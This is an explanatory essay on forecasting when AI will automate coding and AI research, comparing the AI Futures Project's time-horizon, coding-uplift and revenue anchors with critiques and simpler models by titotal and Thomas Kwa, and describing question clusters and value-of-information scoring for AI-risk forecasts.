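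METR can measure the time horizon by giving the same tasks to people and AIs, but the target value is unknown, and the forecasters' guesses are far apart. In an exchange with readers of the April update, Lifland gave the AI Futures Project's two median estimates, one year and 125 years, both at an 80% success rate. Raising the target from one year to 125 years delayed the forecast milestone by 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the 125-fold increase would have taken about 31 months. The delay was shorter because the forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last.

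They expect this because an AI that can beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches one. In December, Kokotajlo found that assuming steady exponential growth instead delayed his forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

The choice of tasks also matters. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%. An AI might therefore have a very long horizon on one kind of programming without being able to replace a company's programmers.

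Measurement will also become harder, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and to time people doing. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR might largely have given up on measuring horizons by 2027. He also noted that an AI that improves on some group of tasks can end up with a shorter horizon because of the way METR fits a curve to the results.

Revenue is easier to follow than uplift, but it measures coding ability less directly. The August model relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from Epoch AI that combines results on many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecasters put current progress at 15 points a year. But they expect revenue growth to slow soon, and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They also have to guess how much the leading company will earn when it gets an Automated Coder.

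Revenue depends on things besides capability, such as the share of compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that competition could keep revenue down however capable AIs became. Another thought that financing deals and wider adoption could raise revenue even if capability didn't improve.

Kokotajlo had wanted to use coding uplift since December, when he called it "a much better trend to extrapolate" if only the data existed. In August, the forecasters gave it the most weight, and Kokotajlo's version gave it about half. They favored it partly because its target is less uncertain. They also expect the extra speed from AI (uplift minus 1) to grow closer to exponentially with capability than the time horizon does, so their forecast depends less on how sharply the curve bends upwards.

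But nobody knows today's uplift very well. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

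The growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration has been getting worse. The two figures are also hard to compare because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

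A reader objected to using uplift as evidence, arguing that a programmer whom AI makes very fast is still a programmer, and that the evidence should be about AI working without one. The reply was that AIs are gradually taking over more of the work until they do all of it, so uplift shows how far along they are. The reply seems right about the trend but wrong that uplift shows how close AIs are to doing all the work. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people concentrate on the remaining 5%, they finish 20 times as fast, but the company still needs them. Automating the last 5% could take another month or another five years, depending on what that work involves.

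The milestone is a little vague because it refers to a choice between losing a company's software engineers and losing its AI for coding, which no company will face in so stark a form. The group has acknowledged this weakness and said the alternatives it considered seemed worse.

### The uplift forecast, step by step

The AI Futures Project offers a simple version of the uplift forecast with only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1:

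months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

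Kokotajlo read the survey evidence as pointing to faster growth in uplift, but he chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months instead, the date would be November 2027.

The forecast is more sensitive to today's uplift than to the uplift the Automated Coder would require. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 100 would delay the Automated Coder by a year, to May 2029. If today's uplift were 1.04, the bottom of METR's range and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would be about May 2030. At Anthropic's average of 4, it would be September 2027. Nobody can observe the required uplift yet, but companies could measure today's uplift properly with good experiments.

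The full model makes three changes:

- The doubling time of uplift minus 1 gets shorter as the Automated Coder approaches. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the forecasters set to level off above 100%, because otherwise there would always be some important tasks that people did better.
- Effective compute can grow faster or slower than today, depending on automation, the supply of researchers and the supply of chips.
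- The forecaster doesn't enter the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. The model calculates the capability level from today's uplift, its current doubling time and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty.

In the median case, the milestone then comes at an uplift of 32. Reaching that at a constant five months per doubling would take almost 25 months, until September 2028. But according to a reader quoting the model's website, Kokotajlo's median with the uplift anchor was October 2027, and the middle 80% of simulations ranged from November 2026 to May 2031. The acceleration in the full model appears to outweigh the higher target.

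### How much the agreement between anchors is worth

All three anchors give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said the methods independently gave basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast.

This response would be justified if the methods agreed independently. Suppose each method alone is typically wrong by two years. If their errors are independent, the average of the three is typically wrong by about 1.2 years. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 1.9 years, so adding the second and third methods barely improves accuracy.

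A high correlation is likely because the same people chose the inputs for every anchor and already had dates in mind. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had used the time horizon to forecast the Automated Coder, with Kokotajlo expecting it in mid-2028 and Lifland in mid-2030. When the group added two anchors in August, its forecasts became only slightly earlier.

The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's result before setting his uplift inputs. His uplift date, at least, can't count as an independent check. The inputs leave plenty of room for such bias. Plausible values for today's uplift alone can move the date by more than two years, as the calculations above show, and the revenue at which an Automated Coder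 arrives is a guess with no past case to constrain it.

A forecaster's overall impression of an AI can affect an input to the forecast. In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That can be reasonable, since an AI that is more useful than its horizon suggested is evidence that a shorter horizon is enough. But if the same impression also raised his estimates of uplift or revenue growth, the three anchors would move together without three separate pieces of evidence.

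In *50*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland whether the numerical forecasts for AI 2027 had shaped its story. Lifland said the takeoff forecast had influenced the spacing of milestones, but otherwise the timelines and takeoff forecasts had mainly served to explain the team's existing reasoning. The team had finished the forecasts late, when changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work.

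The newer model has a better record on this point. In December, it moved the forecasters' dates for full coding automation several years later, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was mostly following the model even though his intuition pointed to an earlier date. He also came to prefer uplift before anyone in the group had worked out what forecast the new anchor would produce.

Even with unbiased inputs, the anchors would share some errors. All three feed into the same projections of compute, staff and research progress, so if chips run short earlier than the group expects, all three dates will be too early. They also reflect the same recent surge in AI coding, which has lengthened horizons, sped up programmers and brought in customers. In December, Kokotajlo thought that some of the recent progress might come from companies expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error,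 faster than they could sustain. If so, all three trends may slow together.

The agreement does rule out some mistakes. If METR's tasks were badly unrepresentative, for example, uplift and revenue could have given a very different date, but they did not. To learn more from the comparison, the group could have different people set the inputs for each anchor without knowing the other anchors' dates.

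### Adjustments outside the model

In addition to the model's result, each forecaster gives an "all-things-considered" forecast that allows for what the model leaves out. The forecasters adjust in different directions.

Lifland moves the Automated Coder later, mainly because the model probably contains mistakes or omissions he doesn't know about. He did the same with the model behind AI 2027, moving the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He also thinks a shortage of useful data could slow progress, whereas in the model, data improves in step with algorithms. In December, these adjustments moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. He allows less for unknown mistakes than he did with the older model because the group has tested the new one more thoroughly.

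He adjusts the takeoff forecast the other way because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could increase the supply of compute. In December, he raised the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%.

Halstead thought the August model was too confident, so he lowered the chances it gave him of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He also capped the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI to allow for AI's effect on chip production, drawing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no cap. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months as well, in case some research steps can't be sped up. Kokotajlo made the smallest change to the first milestone in August, moving it one month earlier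 after comparing events so far with AI 2027.

Such adjustments let a forecaster use knowledge that is hard to put into equations. They also make it harder to trace a date back to its parts, and they can break the order of the chain. A reader of the August post noticed that Kokotajlo's adjusted median was December 2028 for SAR but November 2028 for TED-AI. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should also match the best AI researchers, so SAR should arrive no later than TED-AI. If that holds in every simulated future, SAR's median can't be later either. Adjusting the two distributions separately could reverse the medians, whereas adjusting whole simulated futures, as Halstead did with his limits on takeoff, keeps the milestones in order.

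The August forecasts apply only if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing how much governments might slow AI down. But someone who wants to know when an Automated Coder will actually exist has to add that guess. For example, Halstead puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%. If regulation or a voluntary pause has a one-in-four chance of delaying an otherwise on-time Automated Coder past that date, the probability falls to 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%. One reader wanted another group to publish regular forecasts of government policy to go with these.

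The group's older forecasts treated such delays inconsistently, so a date predicted before August 2026 may differ from one predicted later even if the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

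## The case for models with fewer parts

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so anyone checking its forecasters' dates must follow a long series of guesses. Two people who have studied the group's models in detail argue for ones with fewer parameters. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the older model behind AI 2027 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). Thomas Kwa of METR admires the newer model for its ambition but finds it very complex, and in February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters.

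Extra estimates can make a forecast less accurate. If a forecaster multiplies four estimates, each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of four. With nine such estimates, it is typically off by a factor of eight. The extra parts are worth including only if guessing the total directly would be even less accurate, which experiments can test. titotal accepted that everything in the AI 2027 model might affect progress. But so might regulation, the supply of data and the number of talented people at AI companies, all of which the model left out, and a forecaster who added them would also have to estimate how they interact.

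### A straight line through the time horizon

The simplest alternative is to assume that the time horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR extended its own data this way. The forecast needs only three numbers:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / horizon now)

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and METR had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster guessed a month and a half. With 2,000 working hours in a year, ten years is about 16.3 doublings away, which would take nine and a half years at that rate. A month and a half is ten doublings away, which would take just under six years. titotal reads similar dates, 2035 and 2031, off METR's trend line.

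A constant doubling time is easy to test, because every new AI should fall near the trend line. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, gives an example. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, about 0.8 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out five and a half months earlier. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the long-run trend. The group also counted from April 1, when it published its own forecast, and got a doubling time of about four months. That count seems to leave out a month, and the corrected figure is a little over five months. One new result can't show which rate will last, but this test takes only simple arithmetic, and there is no equivalent for a model with 33 parameters.

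The AI Futures Project lists three things the straight line leaves out: growth in compute and staff may slow down, AI may speed up AI research, and doublings may get easier or harder as horizons lengthen. The first would bend the line down and the second would bend it up, so the straight line is right only if these effects are small or happen to cancel. The forecaster still has to guess a target, which in this example changes the date by almost four years, and decide how much of the past to use. METR's doubling time for 2024 and 2025 alone was about three and a half months, which would halve both waits.

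### How one assumption can set the date

The AI 2027 forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The forecasters' central value for T was 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The formula doesn't include today's horizon or the target. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still produced a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

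The forecasters entered the 10% as a single value. But with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a target of ten years, the wait is 6.1 years if doublings don't get faster, 4.2 years if each is 5% faster than the last, 3.1 years at 10% and 1.8 years at 20%. These figures leave out any help from AI in research, which would shorten every wait.

The newer model has the same parameter, now with a range, under the name "doubling difficulty growth factor". At 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, and below 1, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the last. Kwa found that changing this factor alone could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049. Readers who see dozens of inputs and thousands of simulations might reasonably not realize that the date can depend so heavily on one choice. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly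 defined to pin the factor down.

In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not thought enough about the curve, but concluded that it should have given accelerating growth more weight. One reason is its argument that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. The other is that longer tasks depend on different skills. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes mostly specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills are useful in almost any long task, so an AI that gets better at them should get better at many long tasks at once. titotal doubts this, because AIs learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. An amateur can get through a week's programming job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with years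 of experience.

Even if the group is right that doublings will get easier, it hasn't shown by how much. Lifland estimated how hard various steps would be before he knew what factor his answers implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a factor of 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave 0.7. If each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, reaching an infinite horizon takes about 14 times as long as the first doubling. At 0.7, it takes just over three times as long. Lifland settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

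The group has a good answer to the nanosecond example. If doublings get faster as AIs become more capable, an AI with a tiny horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. But a user has to know to change the starting horizon and the doubling time together.

### Eleven data points and six futures

Past data can't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, with three parameters each, to METR's data and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. METR had just 11 data points at the time, while by titotal's count the simpler of the two AI 2027 models had nine parameters and the other about 14.

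titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

| How the time horizon grows | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each is 10% faster, and AI speeds up research (AI 2027) | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
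| Steady doubling at the rate of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the long-run rate (METR) | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. The first curve has already failed as a forecast of superhuman coders, since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still placed the Automated Coder, a weaker milestone, in the future in August 2026. The others remain possible with at least one of the targets. The table is a strong argument against trusting any single curve because it fits, and METR's straight line is no exception. A preference for the simplest curve is a sensible rule for avoiding false precision, but it isn't evidence that progress will be steady.

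### What the critique changed

The AI 2027 forecasters preferred the more complicated of their two models, which began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks. They wanted to know when AIs would score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. Their write-up showed an S-shaped curve through past scores, with a guessed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve was already close to its maximum and would never reach 1.5. titotal didn't believe that result, but used it to show that nobody can locate the top of an S-shaped curve from its early part.

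The simulation used date ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand, not the fitted curve. The fit gave an 80% range of about one year, from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed these judgements and that forecasters should be free to adjust a trend they have reason to doubt. But it mostly agreed that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, and removed it from the next model.

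A graph published with AI 2027 caused a similar problem. People compared new METR results with its curve to see whether the forecast was on track, but the curve was a simplified sketch that neither model had produced. The group apologised and later found a coding error in the curve. The group also pointed out that the curve had risen faster in 2025 than a typical run of the real model, so the new results would have seemed to support the model better than the sketch.

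titotal's most consequential discovery came from running the model backwards. For 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6 times what people would achieve without AI, as if AI assistance had been holding them back. The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between two estimates. Lifland thought that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. Halfway between the two, the code used their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean to the extra speed alone, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives 0.87 and so a multiplier of 1.87.

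Correcting this delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. After the group addressed every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, raised, and made a few small improvements of its own, the median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

This episode supports both sides. The model was only about 300 lines of code, yet a nine-month error went unnoticed until after publication because the forecasters had not compared the model's output with the past. But titotal could find the error only because the forecasters had written their reasoning down as code. If Lifland had just announced a date, it might have been equally wrong, and a critic would have had no reasoning to correct.

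### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa wanted to keep the feedback from AI to AI research, which the straight line omits, without depending on the time horizon. His model, which took about 15 hours to build and write up, has two equations. The first gives the growth rate of software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is the amount of human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from extra labour and extra compute. β sets how quickly further progress gets harder, as in the AI Futures Model.

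The term L / (1 − f) appears because, as in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. The speed-up is therefore

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

which is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99. Engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole.

A speed-up of 100 here is like having 100 times as many researchers, which doesn't make research go 100 times faster. If α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, 100 times as much labour raises research output only about 2.5-fold. If ζ is 0.7, 100 times as much compute raises research output 25-fold.

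The second equation relates automation to effective compute, C × S:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v, which Kwa calls automation velocity, determines how quickly automation increases with further progress. The share f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

To go from 50% to 99% automation, the left-hand side has to rise from 1 to 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so that factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. In his model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate lasted, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

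The simulation starts in January 2026 with AI able to do between a quarter and half of the tasks. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute growth also slows after 2029. With the uncertain parameters drawn at random, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date because he hasn't thought much about the exact parameter values.

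The date depends mainly on β and v. If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, keeping the same growth rate takes about eight times as much research effort when β is 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, and a thousand times as much when β is 1, the top. Still, a β of 0.9 moves the median date only to 2034, and 1/v has to be above 3.6 to move it to 2036. How research is split between labour and compute matters little, because both are growing fast.

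Kwa deliberately chose three assumptions that make the date later:

- A given increase in effective compute doesn't become more valuable as AI improves, so there is nothing like the accelerating curve for time horizons.
- AI never automates everything, whereas the AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default.
- Doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. The larger model allows a little of this.

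Another simplification makes the date earlier. In Kwa's first equation, infinite compute would produce infinite progress even with a fixed staff, which Lifland considers implausible. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, so the simplification has little effect.

From these results, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. This conclusion is stronger than his analysis supports. He notes that David Rein, whom he consulted, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, and the top of that range gives 2036 or later. He defines a wall as a slowdown in compute and staff growth around 2030, with no breakthrough in AI design and nothing new for companies to spend resources on. People who expect AGI in the 2040s may expect these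 conditions.

### Where the missing assumptions go

titotal also complained that the AI 2027 model was too complicated for so little data. The AI Futures Project agreed that a simpler model is better, other things being equal. But if the forecasters left out something important, they would have to adjust their date for it by intuition, and they thought it more transparent to put a number on it in the model. Drawing a straight line doesn't make a chip shortage less likely. It assumes that the shortage won't matter or that something else will make up for it, and a reader has no number to dispute.

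The same is true of Kwa's model. He treats programming and research taste as one skill, which saves about six parameters but leaves the model unable to forecast takeoff. He also assumes a single path each for future compute and human labour. His compute path after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, and many of his ranges come from other forecasting models and from asking around. His date is therefore weak evidence that the larger model's date is right. But his model does show that a forecaster who accepts those inputs can drop most of the larger model's parts and still expect AI to transform AI research in the 2030s.

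The AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards Kwa's position. He argued in February that rough estimates of coding uplift would give much narrower ranges than the time horizon. In August, the group made uplift its preferred anchor and offered its three-number version as the best simple model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", one being that different views about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different dates. The full model is still useful for showing which simplifications are safe.

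titotal would rather not rely on dates at all, and advises people to make plans that will work under extreme uncertainty. The group agrees with the advice but thinks it's hard to follow without numbers. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a large cost now for benefits over a whole career. Ignoring AGI because forecasts of it are speculative amounts to assuming that it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, or that AI companies' own short forecasts deserve a little weight, and the two would lead to very different plans.

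Kwa's model also lacks the straight line's main advantage, which is that it can be tested on past data. Kwa thinks such a test probably isn't feasible for his model, because it mainly describes the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. The AI Futures Model has a similar problem. Its simulations start in 2012, so the group can compare them with past time horizons, but its only data on past research speed-ups are estimates from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. Experiments on coding uplift would help with both models. A single experiment would improve the estimate of f, and repeating it over several years would show how quickly f rises as AI improves.

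## Choosing near-term questions that bear on a long-range outcome

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both rest on a theory of how AI speeds up AI research. A forecaster who trusts no such theory can use indicators instead. They choose events due within a few years, forecast them, and revise the headline forecast as the outcomes become known. For example, a forecaster with no equation linking programmers' speed to AGI might still expect AGI sooner if a controlled experiment found that AI made programmers five times as fast.

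Forecasters still need some theory of how an event bears on the outcome to say how far it would change their view, even if they never write that theory down. But people with different theories can use the same indicator, and if they state their updates in advance, they will find it harder to explain away an awkward result.

### Clusters of small questions

A question precise enough to have a clear answer is usually too narrow to matter much by itself. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the team that won a forecasting tournament run from 2010 to 2014 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Their team showed that a crowd can accurately forecast well-defined geopolitical events. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out in *Collaborative Intelligence* that the organizers favored questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones more relevant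 to policy.

Tetlock's remedy is the question cluster, a group of short-range questions that each have a clear answer and together "tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates". *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining probabilistic forecasts with scenario planning, in which planners imagine several detailed futures and prepare for each. Scenario planning gives no probabilities, so planners would use question clusters to get early signs of which future is coming.

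At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, turned the proposal into a procedure. They described three futures for 2025, which differed in how tense relations between the United States and China were and how well the American AI industry was doing. For each future, they listed "predictors", the trends that would come before it, and chose statistics to track them. They then asked the users of Foretell, CSET's forecasting site, to forecast the statistics, and compared the answers with a projection of past data:

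trend departure = gap between crowd forecast and projection ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The crowd forecast that trade between the two countries in 2021 would be $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 toward more tension. Three other measures of tension had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight, and the measure with no departure only a tenth, would raise the average to 0.8.

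Page and colleagues could have averaged the predictors to score each future, but they decided against it because a second round of averaging would magnify any errors in their choice of statistics and weights. A deeper problem is that nothing in the formula corresponds to P(U|C), so a trend departure measures how surprising a statistic would be, but not how much that surprise should change anyone's mind about the future in question.

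A later study, *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), based its questions on interviews with people in a policy debate. Page asked 17 people from defence, industry and academia about the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. Ten expected it to improve over five years and seven did not. Page derived 19 statistics and events from their answers, which the interviewees and a crowd of 382 people then forecast. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three of them: public confidence in the military, big technology companies' revenue, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The crowd sided with the group that did not expect improvement on all three. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about one such difference among 19 at the usual 5% threshold.

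The groups also disagreed about P(U|C), or what an event would mean. Nearly half of the hopeful group thought a stronger American technology industry would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group did. Even a perfect crowd forecast of P(C) wouldn't settle this disagreement.

Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative split questions into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, a method that the company Cultivate Labs had adapted from the techniques of US intelligence analysts. For a question about when AGI will arrive, the automation of AI research might be a driver, AI's help with programming a sub-driver, and the result of the next uplift experiment a signal. RAND has since ended the programme and keeps its website as an archive.

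### How much an answer would tell a forecaster

A list of signals can grow to dozens, so forecasters need a way to decide which ones are worth their time. McCaslin and colleagues score each question by its value of information (VOI), using the forecaster's own probabilities.

Suppose that a forecaster puts the chance that AI will match top experts by 2035 (U) at 10%. The same forecaster sees a 20% chance that an experiment before 2029 will find a fivefold speed-up in programming (C), and would then raise U to 30%. These three numbers determine a fourth. Worlds with both C and U account for 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 of the 10 percentage points. The other 4 have to come from the 80% of worlds without C, so

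P(U|not C) = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.05

A forecaster who would triple the estimate if C happened must therefore halve it if C didn't. If halving seems too much, one of the other three numbers has to change.

The average change in the forecast is useless as a score because it is always zero. Here, a one-in-five chance of going up 20 points exactly balances a four-in-five chance of going down 5. VOI instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. For an old probability p and a new one q, it is

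KL(q, p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C), P(U)]

In the example, the divergence is 0.222 bits if C happens and 0.024 if it doesn't, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or about 0.064 bits. To make this number easier to interpret, McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most that the forecaster could possibly learn, which is the value of finding out whether U itself will happen:

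maximum VOI = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When p is 10%, the maximum is 0.469 bits. The question is worth 13.6% of that, which means the forecaster expects the answer to remove that share of their uncertainty about U.

A question usually scores low if the large update it could produce is very unlikely. Suppose C has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening but would raise the probability of U from 10% to 90%. Asking whether C will happen scores only about 0.5% of the maximum, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn that C didn't happen, which lowers the probability of U only to 9.9%.

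However, a question about a rare event can be very informative if U is even rarer. One superforecaster in the study put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance to an event that would raise it to 10%. The question about that event scored 25% of the maximum. By this forecaster's estimates, half of the risk (0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%) lay in worlds where the event happens.

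VOI measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, whether or not they would be right to do so. Someone with a mistaken theory of AI progress could give a high score to a question that has little to do with that progress.

### How far an answer would settle an argument

Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two forecasters. It measures their disagreement about U by adding up how much each would gain from adopting the other's probability if the other were right. VOD is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer to C. Since they may also disagree about how likely C is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds on C.

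Let the forecaster above argue with a sceptic:

| | Forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 10% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 5% |
| P(U given C) | 30% | 15% |
| P(U given not C) | 5% | 0.26% |

The forecaster puts the odds of C at 1 to 4, and the sceptic puts them at 1 to 19. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 8.7, or a probability of 10.3%. If the possible answers are weighted by this probability, learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by about 35%.

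Much of that reduction depends on how KL measures disagreement. If C doesn't happen, the gap between the forecaster's and the sceptic's probabilities shrinks from 9 percentage points to less than 5, and the divergence falls as well. But the forecaster's probability goes from 10 times the sceptic's to 19 times, so someone who thinks about risks in ratios could fairly say the two have moved further apart.

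VOD can also be negative, as when two forecasters agree on U but would disagree once they knew the answer to C. The Forecasting Research Institute has used both measures in a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't.

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce questions with a high value of information (VOI). Their main outcome was extinction, defined as AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023.

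The interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would make them much more worried. They chose the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They usually did the same for two later dates, which produced a chain of events and updated probabilities called a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 for an interview that led to one of the most valuable questions.

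The researchers turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions, adjusting thresholds so that neither outcome was too certain. It was hard to make a question easy to resolve without changing its meaning. One expert had named the arrival of AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation. The resulting question was whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition the expert was using, would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed.

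Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues used these ratings, and rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a smaller set for a slower survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. In that survey and a follow-up, the superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts also took the slower survey, but each answered only some of the questions.

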